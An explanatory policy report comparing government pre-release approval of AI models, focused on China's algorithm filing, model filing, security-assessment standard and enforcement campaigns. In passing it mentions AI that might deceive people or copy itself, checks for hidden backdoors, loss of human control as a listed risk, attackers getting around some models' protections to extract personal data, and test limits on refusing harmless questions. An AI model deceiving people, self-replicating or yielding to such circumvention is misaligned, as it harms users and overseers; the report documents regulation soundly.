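# Government approval of AI models before release: how China, the United States, the European Union and others compare

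## What does it mean to approve an AI model before release?

Approval before release means that a company may not offer an AI model, system or service until a public authority has agreed. Other industries have had such rules for decades. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes similar rules for AI, drawing on the practices of two American agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works out ground and flight tests with the maker of a new aircraft, and the maker may produce and sell the design only once the agency has verified the results. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees trials on thousands of patients and then takes six to ten months to decide on a new drug. Incident reporting is the opposite approach, in which companies sell first and must then tell an authority about any serious failure or harm within a set time.

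Governments have applied both approaches to AI, as well as many in between. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* starts from the legal scholar Anu Bradford's well-known classification of the United States as market-driven, the European Union as rights-oriented and China as state-led. These labels describe political outlooks, not whether anyone can stop a particular release. That depends first on what the company is releasing.

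### Model, system and service

To train an AI model, a computer repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on examples. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as these trained weights together with the architecture, which specifies exactly how the weights turn an input into an output. An AI system is one or more models plus an interface and whatever else makes them usable. For example, a developer builds a chatbot by joining a model to content filters and a user interface (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

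Sun and colleagues sorted the parts of a typical language model product into those that belong to the model and those that do not. The model includes the weights and any adapter, a small set of extra trained weights that modifies the main ones. It does not include the standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation, or a database in which the chatbot looks things up. Content filters are harder to classify because some are simple rules and others are themselves trained. Companies do not keep to this distinction. OpenAI, for example, published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and a "System Card" for GPT-4.

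Official texts are of limited help in defining an AI model. Sun and colleagues found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms in government documents, standards and academic papers, but only 43 definitions of models, many of which describe a model only as part of a system. The *Glossary* of the NTIA, a US government agency, is typical in calling a model a component of an information system. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act defines the difference more clearly, treating a model as a system only once someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

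A service is a system that an operator runs for other people, usually over the internet, and can change or switch off. Some governments, including China's, regulate services, so their rules affect a model only through the services that use it.

Checking only an AI model, or only the service built on it, can leave problems unaddressed, as two cases show. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its underlying model. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures for users, but Sun and colleagues point out that the data may already have been embedded in the model, which the disclosures did not change. In China, a court convicted the developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed the components they had added and not the underlying model, so a check of the model alone could easily have missed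 the problem.

### Where in a model's life a rule can apply

A government can require approval as early as training. Lawmakers who want to act this early often go by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. *Certified Safe* would require the first approval before training starts, partly because a thief can copy an unreleased model.

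The next stage is internal deployment, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. The system is already doing real work, often with fewer safeguards than the version customers later get. Developers commonly give their researchers "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and an internal system may also have permission to change code or start new training runs.

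Whether a law covers internal use of a model can depend on what it means by "deploy". *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, found that in most cases the word could be read to cover more than public or commercial release. Kwon and Casper, who examined laws and bills from 2025, are less reassuring. In one US federal bill, for instance, "deploy" covers only access outside the developer's custody, so the bill's ban on non-compliant deployment could not apply to a system that stays within it. They also see a practical problem that better drafting would not solve. Approval before deployment requires a definite moment when deployment begins, and an internal tool may move gradually from experiment to daily reliance without one. Nuclear regulators deal with a similar problem by keeping inspectors on site.

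A developer may then give access to selected partners. Anthropic offered its Mythos model to a handful of organisations under the name Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has a comparable programme for cybersecurity called Daybreak. A rule that applies only on release to "the public" would probably not cover such arrangements, but one that applies when any "third party" gets access would.

Developers usually release a model to the public as a chatbot or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. In both cases the weights stay on computers the developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, correct faults and withdraw access.

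A developer loses that control when it publishes a model's weights. The weights are in effect a computer file, and once anyone can download it, as with an open-weight model, nobody can recall the copies. The IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, which summarises the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, notes that misuse of these models is especially hard to prevent and trace. An order to withdraw an open-weight model would bind the developer and perhaps the websites that host the file, but it would do little about copies already on other people's machines, so a check made after release would come too late to undo much.

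### Forms of control

Authorities have several instruments for each of these points. The order here runs from the most power over a release to the least.

| Form of control | What happens before release | Example outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Licence or approval | The authority examines the product and must say yes | A new airliner design needs the FAA's certificate |
| Filing that the authority must accept | The company submits evidence, and the authority may refuse it | The US drug law of 1938 gave the FDA 60 days to refuse a new drug |
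| Certification | The maker or an independent body checks the product against set requirements | An EU toy maker can often certify its own toys; a lift needs an outside body |
| Notification | The company informs the authority and may go ahead | A cosmetics company enters each product in an EU database before selling it |
| Published disclosure | The company informs the public | Packaged food carries a nutrition label |
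| Voluntary testing | The company may take a test or decline | European crash-test ratings award stars that no car needs in order to go on sale |
| Incident reporting alone | Nothing | A US toaster maker must report a serious hazard within 24 hours of learning of it |

The difference between a licence and a filing is mostly whether a company can release its product if the regulator doesn't respond. An overworked regulator therefore delays products that need a licence, but lets them through if it only has a deadline to object. American drug law adopted such a deadline after a mass poisoning in 1937. The S.E. Massengill Company had sold a liquid medicine that it had checked for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The following year, Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new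 drug was safe, but allowed them to start selling it if the FDA did not object within 60 days. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe.

With certification, the authority may never look at the product beforehand. In EU law, a conformity assessment is a check, by the maker or an independent body, that a product meets the legal requirements before sale. The value of the check depends on who wrote the requirements and whether the checker is free to fail the product.

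The lower end of the ranking is more debatable. Voluntary testing ranks above incident reporting only because it happens before release. A government could reasonably prefer mandatory reporting, because a company can be penalized for failing to report but not for declining a voluntary test. Most governments do not have to choose between them. AI regimes combine instruments, much as drug regulation requires a company to get approval and also to report side effects afterwards.

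### When the name and the effect differ

A procedure's official name does not reliably show where it belongs in this ranking. Car registration, for example, is a list of cars if the office must issue a number plate to everyone who brings the right papers, but a system of permission if the office may refuse a plate and driving without one is an offence.

AI registers differ in the same way. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes a portal on which AI developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must register by 1 January 2027. According to Kwon and Casper, the registration identifies the developers without revealing which systems they run internally, so the register is just a list of developers. China's algorithm filing is harder to classify. The second part of the University of Turku essay treats it as a transparency measure, but the first part reports that local regulators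 have acted against AI services that had not filed. That enforcement shows that filing is compulsory, but not that it is a form of approval. For that, a regulator would have to be able to keep a service off the market by refusing the filing or never issuing the filing number.

The word "voluntary" also needs caution. Tam (2026), in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, describes US federal safeguards for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, as largely voluntary and notes that bills to require evaluation before deployment have not become law. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, considers the federal review of these models a licensing system in practice, though not in law. In July, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing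 frontier models*, had already listed whether the review was voluntary as an open question.

These descriptions can be reconciled because a government has other ways to punish a refusal. It can withhold contracts, open an investigation or restrict exports. A developer that expects any of these will wait for approval that no statute requires, which amounts to de facto licensing. The evidence for such licensing is less clear than the text of a law. CNBC (2026), in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, relied on two unnamed people for its claim that the administration was choosing who could use new models, and a White House official denied that the government gives approvals. The same article states that OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. Following a request may delay a release as long as a formal refusal would, but the company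 has no written decision to appeal.

### Four questions and a test case

Four questions help to get past the names, and they apply to every regime:

1. What triggers the duty? It may be the amount of training compute, the developer's revenue, the intended use or the fact that the public will have access.
2. Who decides? The answer may be a ministry, a local office, an independent body or the developer itself.
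3. Can the decision-maker stop the release beforehand? This separates approval from everything that only resembles it.
4. What is the sanction? Fines and withdrawal orders are the usual ones, but informal punishment counts too if developers act on the fear of it.

A company that plans to sell a new drug in the United States must first get approval from the FDA. If it sells the drug without approval, it risks seizure of the product and prosecution. A toaster maker decides for itself when to start selling, but once a hazard is discovered, it must report the hazard or face a penalty.

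One way to compare the AI regimes on equal terms is to apply each to the same invented company. The company has yearly revenue of 1 billion dollars, twice New York's registration threshold, and has trained a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. That much computation would take 25,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, about three months of continuous running. A regime aimed at frontier developers would be expected to cover a model this large.

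The company plans to offer the model in four ways: as a public chatbot, as an API that other businesses will use to build products the company has not seen, as a hospital triage tool that sorts arriving patients by urgency, and as weights that anyone can download. A wrong answer from the triage tool could delay treatment for someone who is seriously ill. The same model underlies all four, but a regulator of services might look only at the chatbot, and a medical regulator only at the triage tool. A rule based on training compute would apply before the company had chosen any of the four.

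## How does China's registration of algorithms and AI services work?

China's rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and have little to do with how the company in the test case trained its model. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the agency responsible for online content. Three sets of rules from 2022 and 2023 require companies to file details of their algorithms, but as written they allow a company to file after launch. In practice, officials have added a stricter procedure that a public chatbot has to complete before launch.

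### Three layers of rules

The first layer is a set of provisions on recommendation algorithms, in force since 1 March 2022. They cover personalised feeds, rankings, search filters and the dispatching of workers, as well as "generative or synthetic" algorithms, according to DigiChina's English translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022).

Article 24 requires a provider whose service could influence public opinion to file its algorithm within 10 working days of starting to offer the service. The filing includes the provider's name, the type of algorithm, the field of use, a self-assessment report and a description for the public. The national or local cyberspace office then has 30 working days to respond. Under Article 25, it accepts the filing and issues a number if the documents are complete, and otherwise refuses and explains why.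 Incomplete paperwork is the only ground for refusal in that article, so on paper algorithm filing is closer to registration than to approval.

The second layer, in force since January 2023, covers "deep synthesis", or technology that generates text, speech, music, images or virtual people. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a legal survey written for companies, notes that the rules may cover short-video platforms, AI dubbing and virtual idols. They extend algorithm filing to "technical supporters", which supply the technology behind someone else's service. One model can therefore need two filings. Baidu filed its ERNIE model once as a service provider, for its consumer app and website, and again as a technical supporter, for its business products, according to the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. In July 2023 a leading app store operator cited the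 deep synthesis rules when it removed nearly 100 apps connected with ChatGPT, according to 解 and 赵 (2023) in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*.

The third layer is the Interim Measures for generative AI, which seven government bodies issued in July 2023 and which took effect on 15 August. Article 17, as translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), requires providers of the services it covers to carry out a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions" and to file their algorithms under the 2022 rules. The Measures do not describe the assessment or give a pass mark. They also create no permit of their own, since Article 23 only restates that providers must obtain any permit another law requires.

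Officials at first filled this gap with an assessment procedure from 2018 for new technologies and applications, which also involved the police. According to Bit Wise, that arrangement was temporary. Model filing, a separate procedure for generative AI, soon replaced it.

### Which services have to file

All three layers require a service to file if it has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability". Neither the 2022 provisions nor the Interim Measures define the phrase, but a 2018 regulation on security assessments applies it to forums, chat rooms, public accounts, short video, live streaming and similar services, and to any other service that gives the public a channel for opinion or can mobilise people for a particular activity.

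A chatbot that talks to one person at a time does not fit this description well. Bit Wise, which is based on official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024, found that officials still apply the trigger to practically all generative AI offered to the public. Some people in the industry reported that officials had even included products meant only for business customers. The trigger does not depend on training compute, revenue or measured capability, so a small company with a poetry app can meet it as easily as a frontier developer.

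Under Article 2, the Interim Measures do not apply to companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore train a model of any size, test it and use it for its own work without filing it. A company that sells only abroad is also exempt.

The invented company clearly has to complete model filing for its public chatbot. It probably has to for the API as well, since Article 22 counts anyone who provides generative AI through a programmable interface as a service provider. This is less certain if only a few businesses use the API internally.

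How the hospital triage tool is classified depends on who uses it. It looks like internal use if only nurses use it, but like a public service if patients open it on their phones. The downloadable weights are the hardest to classify. The Measures regulate providing a service, and a file on a website does not generate content until somebody runs it. On that reading, the duty to file would fall on whoever used the weights to run a public service in China.

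If the company were based abroad, it would also have to consider Article 20, which lets the CAC have other authorities take "technical measures" against a foreign service that breaks the rules.

### Model filing, step by step

Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for companies in that city, describes the procedure as follows:

1. The company contacts the cyberspace office of its province and receives a filing form.
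2. It prepares the documents that the form and the assessment criteria call for.
3. It carries out its own assessment, writes up the results and sets up test accounts.
4. It submits the documents and the accounts to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the service. If the service fails, the company corrects the documents or adjusts the model in line with the office's feedback and submits again. If it passes, the office forwards the case to the CAC.
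6. The CAC reviews the documents again and makes its own technical review. If the service passes, the CAC issues a filing number and publishes it. If not, the company has to file again.

The documents include the security assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for the people who label training data, the list of blocked keywords, and the test questions. The company must also describe its training data and how its algorithm works.

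Officials receive two kinds of test account, one with the company's additional content controls and one without. The second shows officials answers from the model that those controls might block. So although China regulates services, officials also test something close to the bare model in this part of the procedure.

Step 5 can take several rounds. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed described companies retraining a model repeatedly until the CAC was satisfied with its behaviour. One said a company cannot really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again, though some may have to keep doing so for a long time.

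Some of the lawyers interviewed believed that the CAC had handed the testing to outside agencies. Others disagreed about whether provincial offices test services themselves or only forward the documents. According to the Guangzhou guide, the provincial office in Guangdong does test services, but practice elsewhere may differ.

### Application registration

A company that builds a product on someone else's model may qualify for a lighter procedure called application registration. It covers public products that directly call, usually through an API, a model that has already completed model filing. The company doesn't submit a security assessment report, but under the Guangzhou guide it still submits test accounts, blocked keywords and test questions. Checking the product makes sense because the components a developer adds can make it unlawful even if the model is acceptable, as the AlienChat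 case showed.

The CAC's role in registration is unclear. The Guangzhou guide describes the same chain of review for both procedures, up to the national office. But MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), which summarises the CAC's announcement, describes registration as the work of local regulators.

| | Algorithm filing | Model filing | Application registration |
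|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Providers and technical supporters that meet the trigger | Public generative AI services with their own or a modified model | Public products that directly call a filed model |
| When | Within 10 working days after launch | Before launch | Before launch |
| Assessment document | Self-assessment of the algorithm | Full security assessment report | No security assessment report |
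| Who decides | National or local office | Provincial office, then the CAC | Local office |
| Result | Algorithm filing number | Model filing number | "Launch number" |

These procedures can overlap. According to Bit Wise, a company with a public chatbot typically completes algorithm filing, which is largely a formality, before going through model filing. Chinese lawyers call this the "dual registration system".

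### Written law and administrative practice

The written law sets out what triggers the requirements, the exemptions, and the duties to carry out a security assessment and file an algorithm. It also sets the only deadlines, both for algorithm filing. The provider has 10 working days and the office has 30.

Most of what makes model filing demanding comes from administrative practice. The Interim Measures do not mention test accounts, rounds of feedback, a separate filing for models or a lighter route for applications. Article 19 requires providers to explain their models and give technical help when officials inspect a service, but it does not require them to wait for the result before launching. One lawyer told Bit Wise, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later." Legislation may now be following. In July 2026 China's main planning agency announced faster work on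 a general AI law, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits and Tree.

Two scholars quoted by Bit Wise reached opposite conclusions about the system, partly because the law differs from practice. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that many firms only had to register their security assessments with local offices and did not need a licence. Matt Sheehan found that regulators treated registration more like licensing, because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety.

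The Guangzhou guide supports Sheehan's view of model filing, because an office that tests a service, sends it back for changes and issues a number only when it passes is deciding whether the service may launch. Zhang's description fits application registration better, although the office looks at more than a form there too. Model filing is also stricter in one respect than the American drug law of 1938, because a company gets no filing number if the regulator doesn't respond.

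### The standard behind the security assessment

The Measures do not describe the assessment, so companies rely on a technical standard. A national committee on cybersecurity standards published the first version, TC260-003, in February 2024. According to CSET's translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), providers should complete an assessment against the standard when they file and submit the report. They may do the assessment themselves or hire an outside agency. If they do it themselves, the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for the assessment and for its legal part must sign the report.

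A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed and took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) lists Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek among the standard's drafters, along with a research institute of the police ministry. Some of the companies that have to pass the assessment therefore helped write the standard.

Both versions divide unacceptable content into the same 31 risks:

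- Eight concern "socialist core values". They include subversion of state power, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism, obscenity and false information.
- Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, sex, age or health.
- Five are commercial, such as copyright infringement and the disclosure of trade secrets.
- Seven concern the rights of individuals, including privacy, reputation and physical or mental health.
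- Two concern inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information, psychological counselling and finance.

The assessment starts with the training data. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, the company must check a random sample, and it can't use the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It checks again after collection. Reviewers then check at least 4,000 random items for each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. The company also screens at least 10% of the data with software, and at least 98% of that must be acceptable.

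To test the model's answers, the company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and updates it every month. The bank must have at least 50 questions for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks, and at least 20 for each of the others. People judge the answers to at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and software also judges the answers to at least 1,000. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

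Two more question banks, with at least 500 questions each, test when the model refuses to answer. The first contains questions it should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of a random sample of 300 or more. The second contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health. The model may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of the same size, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse all political questions.

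Two invented models show how the marks work together:

| Test | Pass mark | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 answers judged by people | At least 90% acceptable | 930 (93%) | 970 (97%) |
| 1,000 answers judged by software | At least 90% acceptable | 915 (91.5%) | 965 (96.5%) |
| 300 questions it should refuse | At least 95% refused | 288 (96%) | 297 (99%) |
| 300 questions it should answer | At most 5% refused | 12 (4%) | 24 (8%) |
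| Result | | Passes | Fails |

Model B gives fewer unacceptable answers than Model A, but it refuses 24 harmless questions, which is over the limit of 15. A model must meet every threshold in this group to comply with the 2025 standard.

The 90% mark applies to all the answers taken together, so a model can pass even if it fails every question on one topic. A bank of 2,000 questions may contain only 50 about separatism, and a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of those. A model could give an unacceptable answer to all 25 and still score 97.5% if its other answers were acceptable. A model that gives acceptable answers 89% of the time would also pass a single sample of 1,000 by chance about one time in six. Officials may be stricter when they use the test accounts themselves. Bit Wise found no official description of their tests, though everyone interviewed expected control of content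 to be the top priority.

The standard that sets these numbers is also recommended rather than compulsory, as the letters GB/T indicate, and some of the numbers carry less weight than others. The 90% threshold for answers and the 5% limit for data sources are in the main text, while the 96% and 98% thresholds for training data and the thresholds for refusals are in an appendix "for reference". CSET doubts how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts when Chinese companies are competing hard and releasing new models quickly. But the standard's introduction lists filing and registration among its purposes, and a company that needs a filing number has good reason to meet the thresholds even though they are only recommended.

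The two versions differ in other ways. The 2024 text let a company report that it did not meet a requirement if it explained why and, where its measures had fallen short, how it planned to comply. It also told providers building on another company's foundation model to use only filed models. The 2025 text omits this rule, though application registration still depends on a filed model. It also drops a paragraph that asked companies, without setting a test or pass mark, to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help make biological weapons. It adds checks for hidden backdoors in models and requirements for models that run on a user's own device. The device requirements became relevant in July 2026, when the CAC announced that seven generative AI services running on mobile phones had completed filing, according to Merits and Tree.

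### How many services have filed, and how long it takes

The CAC's cumulative totals have grown quickly:

| Date | Model filings | Application registrations |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 64 | |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |

MLex gives the totals for the end of 2025 and the number added that year (446 filings and 330 registrations), and I subtracted to get the figures for the end of 2024. The April figures add the numbers from two later announcements. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) recorded 48 filings and 46 registrations for January and February, and Digital Policy Alert later recorded 72 and 49 for March and April. If all these totals were counted the same way, another 120 services completed model filing in May and June, as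 many as in the first four months of the year.

The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) reports that the city had more than 200 filed models in January, or 30% of the national total, and 147 registered applications.

These totals do not give a pass rate, because the CAC publishes only the services that succeed. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr estimated that China had 305 models and that about 45% had completed filing. Bit Wise warns against treating the rest as failures. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305, and some of those institutions may never have planned a public service.

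There is no comparable national figure for how long a filing takes. The 2022 provisions set a limit of 30 working days, but only for algorithm filings with complete documents, and the Guangzhou guide gives no time limit for any stage of model filing. Beijing claims to have cut the time from four months to two, but it is unclear whether that includes the weeks a company spends preparing its documents or retraining a model between rounds.

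The CAC has acknowledged that the procedure is a burden. In August 2024 its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve model filing and reduce the cost to companies. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling with the number of filings and was considering limiting the full procedure to high-risk models.

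## What does China's system enforce, and what does it miss?

A company that launches a chatbot in China without a filing number is more likely to have it taken down than to pay a large fine. Officials often first tell the company to withdraw the product and file properly, and they rely on app stores to carry out many removals. But the best-known cases concern what an AI service produced rather than a missing filing.

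### What happens to services that have not filed

*China TMT*, a newsletter from the law firm Bird & Bird, gives the most detailed account of enforcement. It describes a campaign in Shanghai that the city's cyberspace office reported on in November 2025. App stores removed 54 apps that used generative AI in breach of the rules. The office rechecked 26 websites that it had earlier told to withdraw AI functions, and it penalised three websites that had refused to correct their violations. It spared five others a penalty because these were their first known violations, which included lacking a security assessment and offering a tool for ghostwriting academic papers. Those five still had to withdraw the functions, and the office advised them on filing.

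The three penalties were the office's first under the Interim Measures, which had taken effect more than two years earlier. The newsletter does not name the websites or give the size of the penalties.

Officials have announced much larger totals for other campaigns. The figures below come from TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025), The Star's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) and two state media reports: Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* and Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026).

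| Campaign | Products removed or otherwise dealt with | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, from late April 2025 | About 2,700 AI agents | Six types of violation, including "undressing" tools, cloned faces and voices, and unregistered services |
| National, from April 2025 | More than 3,500 AI products | Various breaches of AI rules |
| National, first phase, from April 2026 | More than 14,000 websites, apps and agents | Missing filings, weak safety review, poisoned training data, missing labels |
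| National, second phase, reported in September 2026 | More than 2,400 websites and apps | False information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors |

None of these totals shows the number of services that officials removed for failing to file. An "AI product" can also be as small as a chatbot character on someone else's platform.

App stores can stop an unfiled app before anyone installs it. Huawei's store added a special review of generative AI filings, according to Global Times, and Xinhua reports that Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo have tightened their checks on developers and rechecked apps already on sale. But app stores can't block a service that runs only on a website or that businesses reach through an API.

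In April 2026, regulators acted against the video editor CapCut, the image generator Dreamina and the virtual-character app Catbox for failing to label AI content properly. China Daily reports that officials summoned the operators, issued warnings, ordered corrections and penalised the staff responsible.

The most serious case involved AlienChat, a companion app whose two developers were convicted by a Shanghai court in September 2025. According to Cao (2026), the app ran on an overseas model, and one developer was sentenced to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026) reports that the app had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of them paying. The court sampled 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and found obscene material in 3,618 (29%). *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance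 Trial* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the appeal court adjourned the case in January 2026 to get expert opinions on the technology.

The charge in the AlienChat case was producing pornographic material for profit, which would have been a crime with or without a filing. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, still mention the case when they warn companies about operating without a filing. They expect officials to take down an unfiled service particularly if it has many users or generates illegal content. If they are right, a small service that generates no illegal content might operate unfiled for a long time.

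### Penalties

The Interim Measures set no fines of their own and rely on other laws for penalties. Where those laws contain no penalty, officials can issue a warning and order corrections, then suspend the service if the company refuses to make them. The 2022 provisions allow a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for failing to complete algorithm filing, but only if the company refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious.

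The Cybersecurity Law allows much larger fines. Chambers' *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China* describes its October 2025 amendment as the first to put the safe development of AI into a statute. Since January 2026, the maximum fine under the amended law has been 10 million yuan, about $1.5 million, for security failures or prohibited content with especially serious consequences. A missing filing alone would not normally qualify. Even the maximum would be only 0.15% of the invented company's yearly revenue, so losing access to Chinese users would be a bigger threat.

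The CAC publishes only successful filings, so nobody outside the government knows how many it refuses or how many companies give up partway through. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell how strict the procedure is.

### What the assessment looks for

To file, a company must disclose its training data, content controls, risk management, human oversight and assessments of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, according to Yin and colleagues. But the test questions concentrate on politics and discrimination. The advocacy group Human Rights in China argues in its *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) that political requirements are increasingly part of how AI systems are designed and operated.

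Companies that pass the assessment do not always keep to it. Police cybersecurity officials inspected models and services that had already completed filing or registration, and found problems with the source, labelling or use of training data at more than 60% of the companies. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题*, some leading developers had left the vetting and training of their data labellers entirely to contractors. Attackers could get around some models' protections and obtain personal data or internal passwords.

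The police concluded that most operators concentrate on reducing wrong output from their models and neglect to control how the output and data are used. They also said that filing is an entry procedure and should not be taken as proof of safety. The newspaper does not explain how the police chose the companies, so the 60% may not apply to filed services in general. Still, training data is one of the main subjects of the assessment, and these companies had presumably satisfied officials about it.

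### Dangerous capabilities

The assessment shows even less about whether a model could cause severe harm. A bank of test questions can show that a chatbot refuses to explain how to break into a computer network, but not whether the model could do it. To find out, testers would have to give the model a realistic hacking task, preferably with its safeguards switched off, and see how far it got. Tests for help with biological weapons or for autonomous action also have to measure what the model can do. The standard contains no such tests, and since 2025 companies are no longer even asked to watch for these dangers. Officials could run their own tests through the test account without added controls, but there is no public evidence that they do.

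China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025, lists the loss of human control and the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the risks of AI. But the framework is guidance, and a company does not have to pass any test in it to get a filing number. Chambers presents it mainly as a Chinese proposal for international agreement.

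New ethics rules from March 2026 come closer to a binding check. They apply to companies, universities, research institutes and health institutions that carry out AI work in China, so they can cover a model that never reaches the public. According to the law firm Han Kun (2026), an institution's own ethics committee makes the first review. Outside experts then have to review three types of high-risk work:

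- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect people's emotions or health
- models that can steer public opinion
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety is at stake

An autonomous system for running a power grid would probably fall into the third group. A general-purpose model with strong hacking skills might not fall into any of them, because the groups depend largely on a system's role rather than its measured ability. Services that have completed filing can also skip the expert review if their filing included an ethics review.

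### Updates, internal use and open weights

A filing may also describe a model that the company has since replaced. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian examined more than 6,000 registry records up to November 2025 and found that they track families of models, not versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, share a single entry. Only a few developers refiled after updates, in 2022 and 2023. Officials may examine some updates privately, but outsiders cannot tell. On this evidence, the invented company could file a modest chatbot, receive its number and later release its much more powerful model under the same product name.

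The exemptions for internal use and for services sold only abroad suit a system built to protect public opinion within China. They make less sense for severe risks, because thieves can steal a model used only internally, and a model sold only abroad could still help someone attack computers in China. Qian adds that military research and tools built for a single business customer do not appear in the registry either.

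The system has a similar limit with open weights. When DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025, people anywhere could download them immediately, but companies that wanted to offer the model to the Chinese public still had to go through officials. Qian found a surge in registered products about three months after the release, and another in newly developed models after about six, which roughly matches the time needed for building and review. The procedure therefore delayed Chinese services built on the weights but not the spread of the weights. Officials can remove files afterwards, as they did with nine illegal open-source datasets during the 2026 campaign, but they can't remove copies on foreign computers.

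Some companies do not realise that the rules cover them. The police found that many businesses calling a filed model through an API believed the model's developer was responsible for compliance, but products built this way need their own registration.

### The extra assessment for companion services

Rules in force since 15 July 2026 require another assessment for services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as virtual partners. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research are exempt if they don't involve such interaction. The invented company's triage tool would probably be exempt too, but its chatbot would need the assessment if the company gave it a companion mode.

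The provider must assess the service and send a report to the provincial cyberspace office:

- before launching the service or adding such features to an existing one
- when new technology changes it significantly
- when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users
- when it may threaten national security or the public interest

The report covers training data, the number and ages of users, how long they use the service, and how the provider recognises and responds to a user in crisis. It must also explain how the provider protects children and elderly people. Providers may not offer virtual partners or family members to minors, and they must notify a guardian or emergency contact if a user's life appears to be in danger.

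The assessment comes before launch, but Latham & Watkins do not describe a duty to wait for approval. Provincial offices review the reports on paper once a year and can order a new assessment or inspect a company that has not done one. App stores, however, must check the assessment and filing before they list an app, so they can refuse it. A major change also requires a new report, which partly closes the gap for updates.

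Fines reach 100,000 yuan for serious violations, or 200,000 if someone's life or health is harmed. *‘I still miss him’* (Fu, 2026) reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent nonetheless shut down companion services to comply with the rules, which led to protests from users who had lost a virtual partner. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang doubted that this would do much to stop such services, because companies were working on alternatives. ByteDance, for instance, directed users to another of its apps for building AI characters.

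### What growth in filings can prove

China's AI industry has grown quickly under these rules. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* counted 3,739 registered generative AI tools from roughly 2,000 companies in April 2025, with 250 to 300 more being registered each month. Qian found that private companies led both in developing models and in using them in products. This is good evidence that a government can require approval for public AI services without preventing a large and competitive industry.

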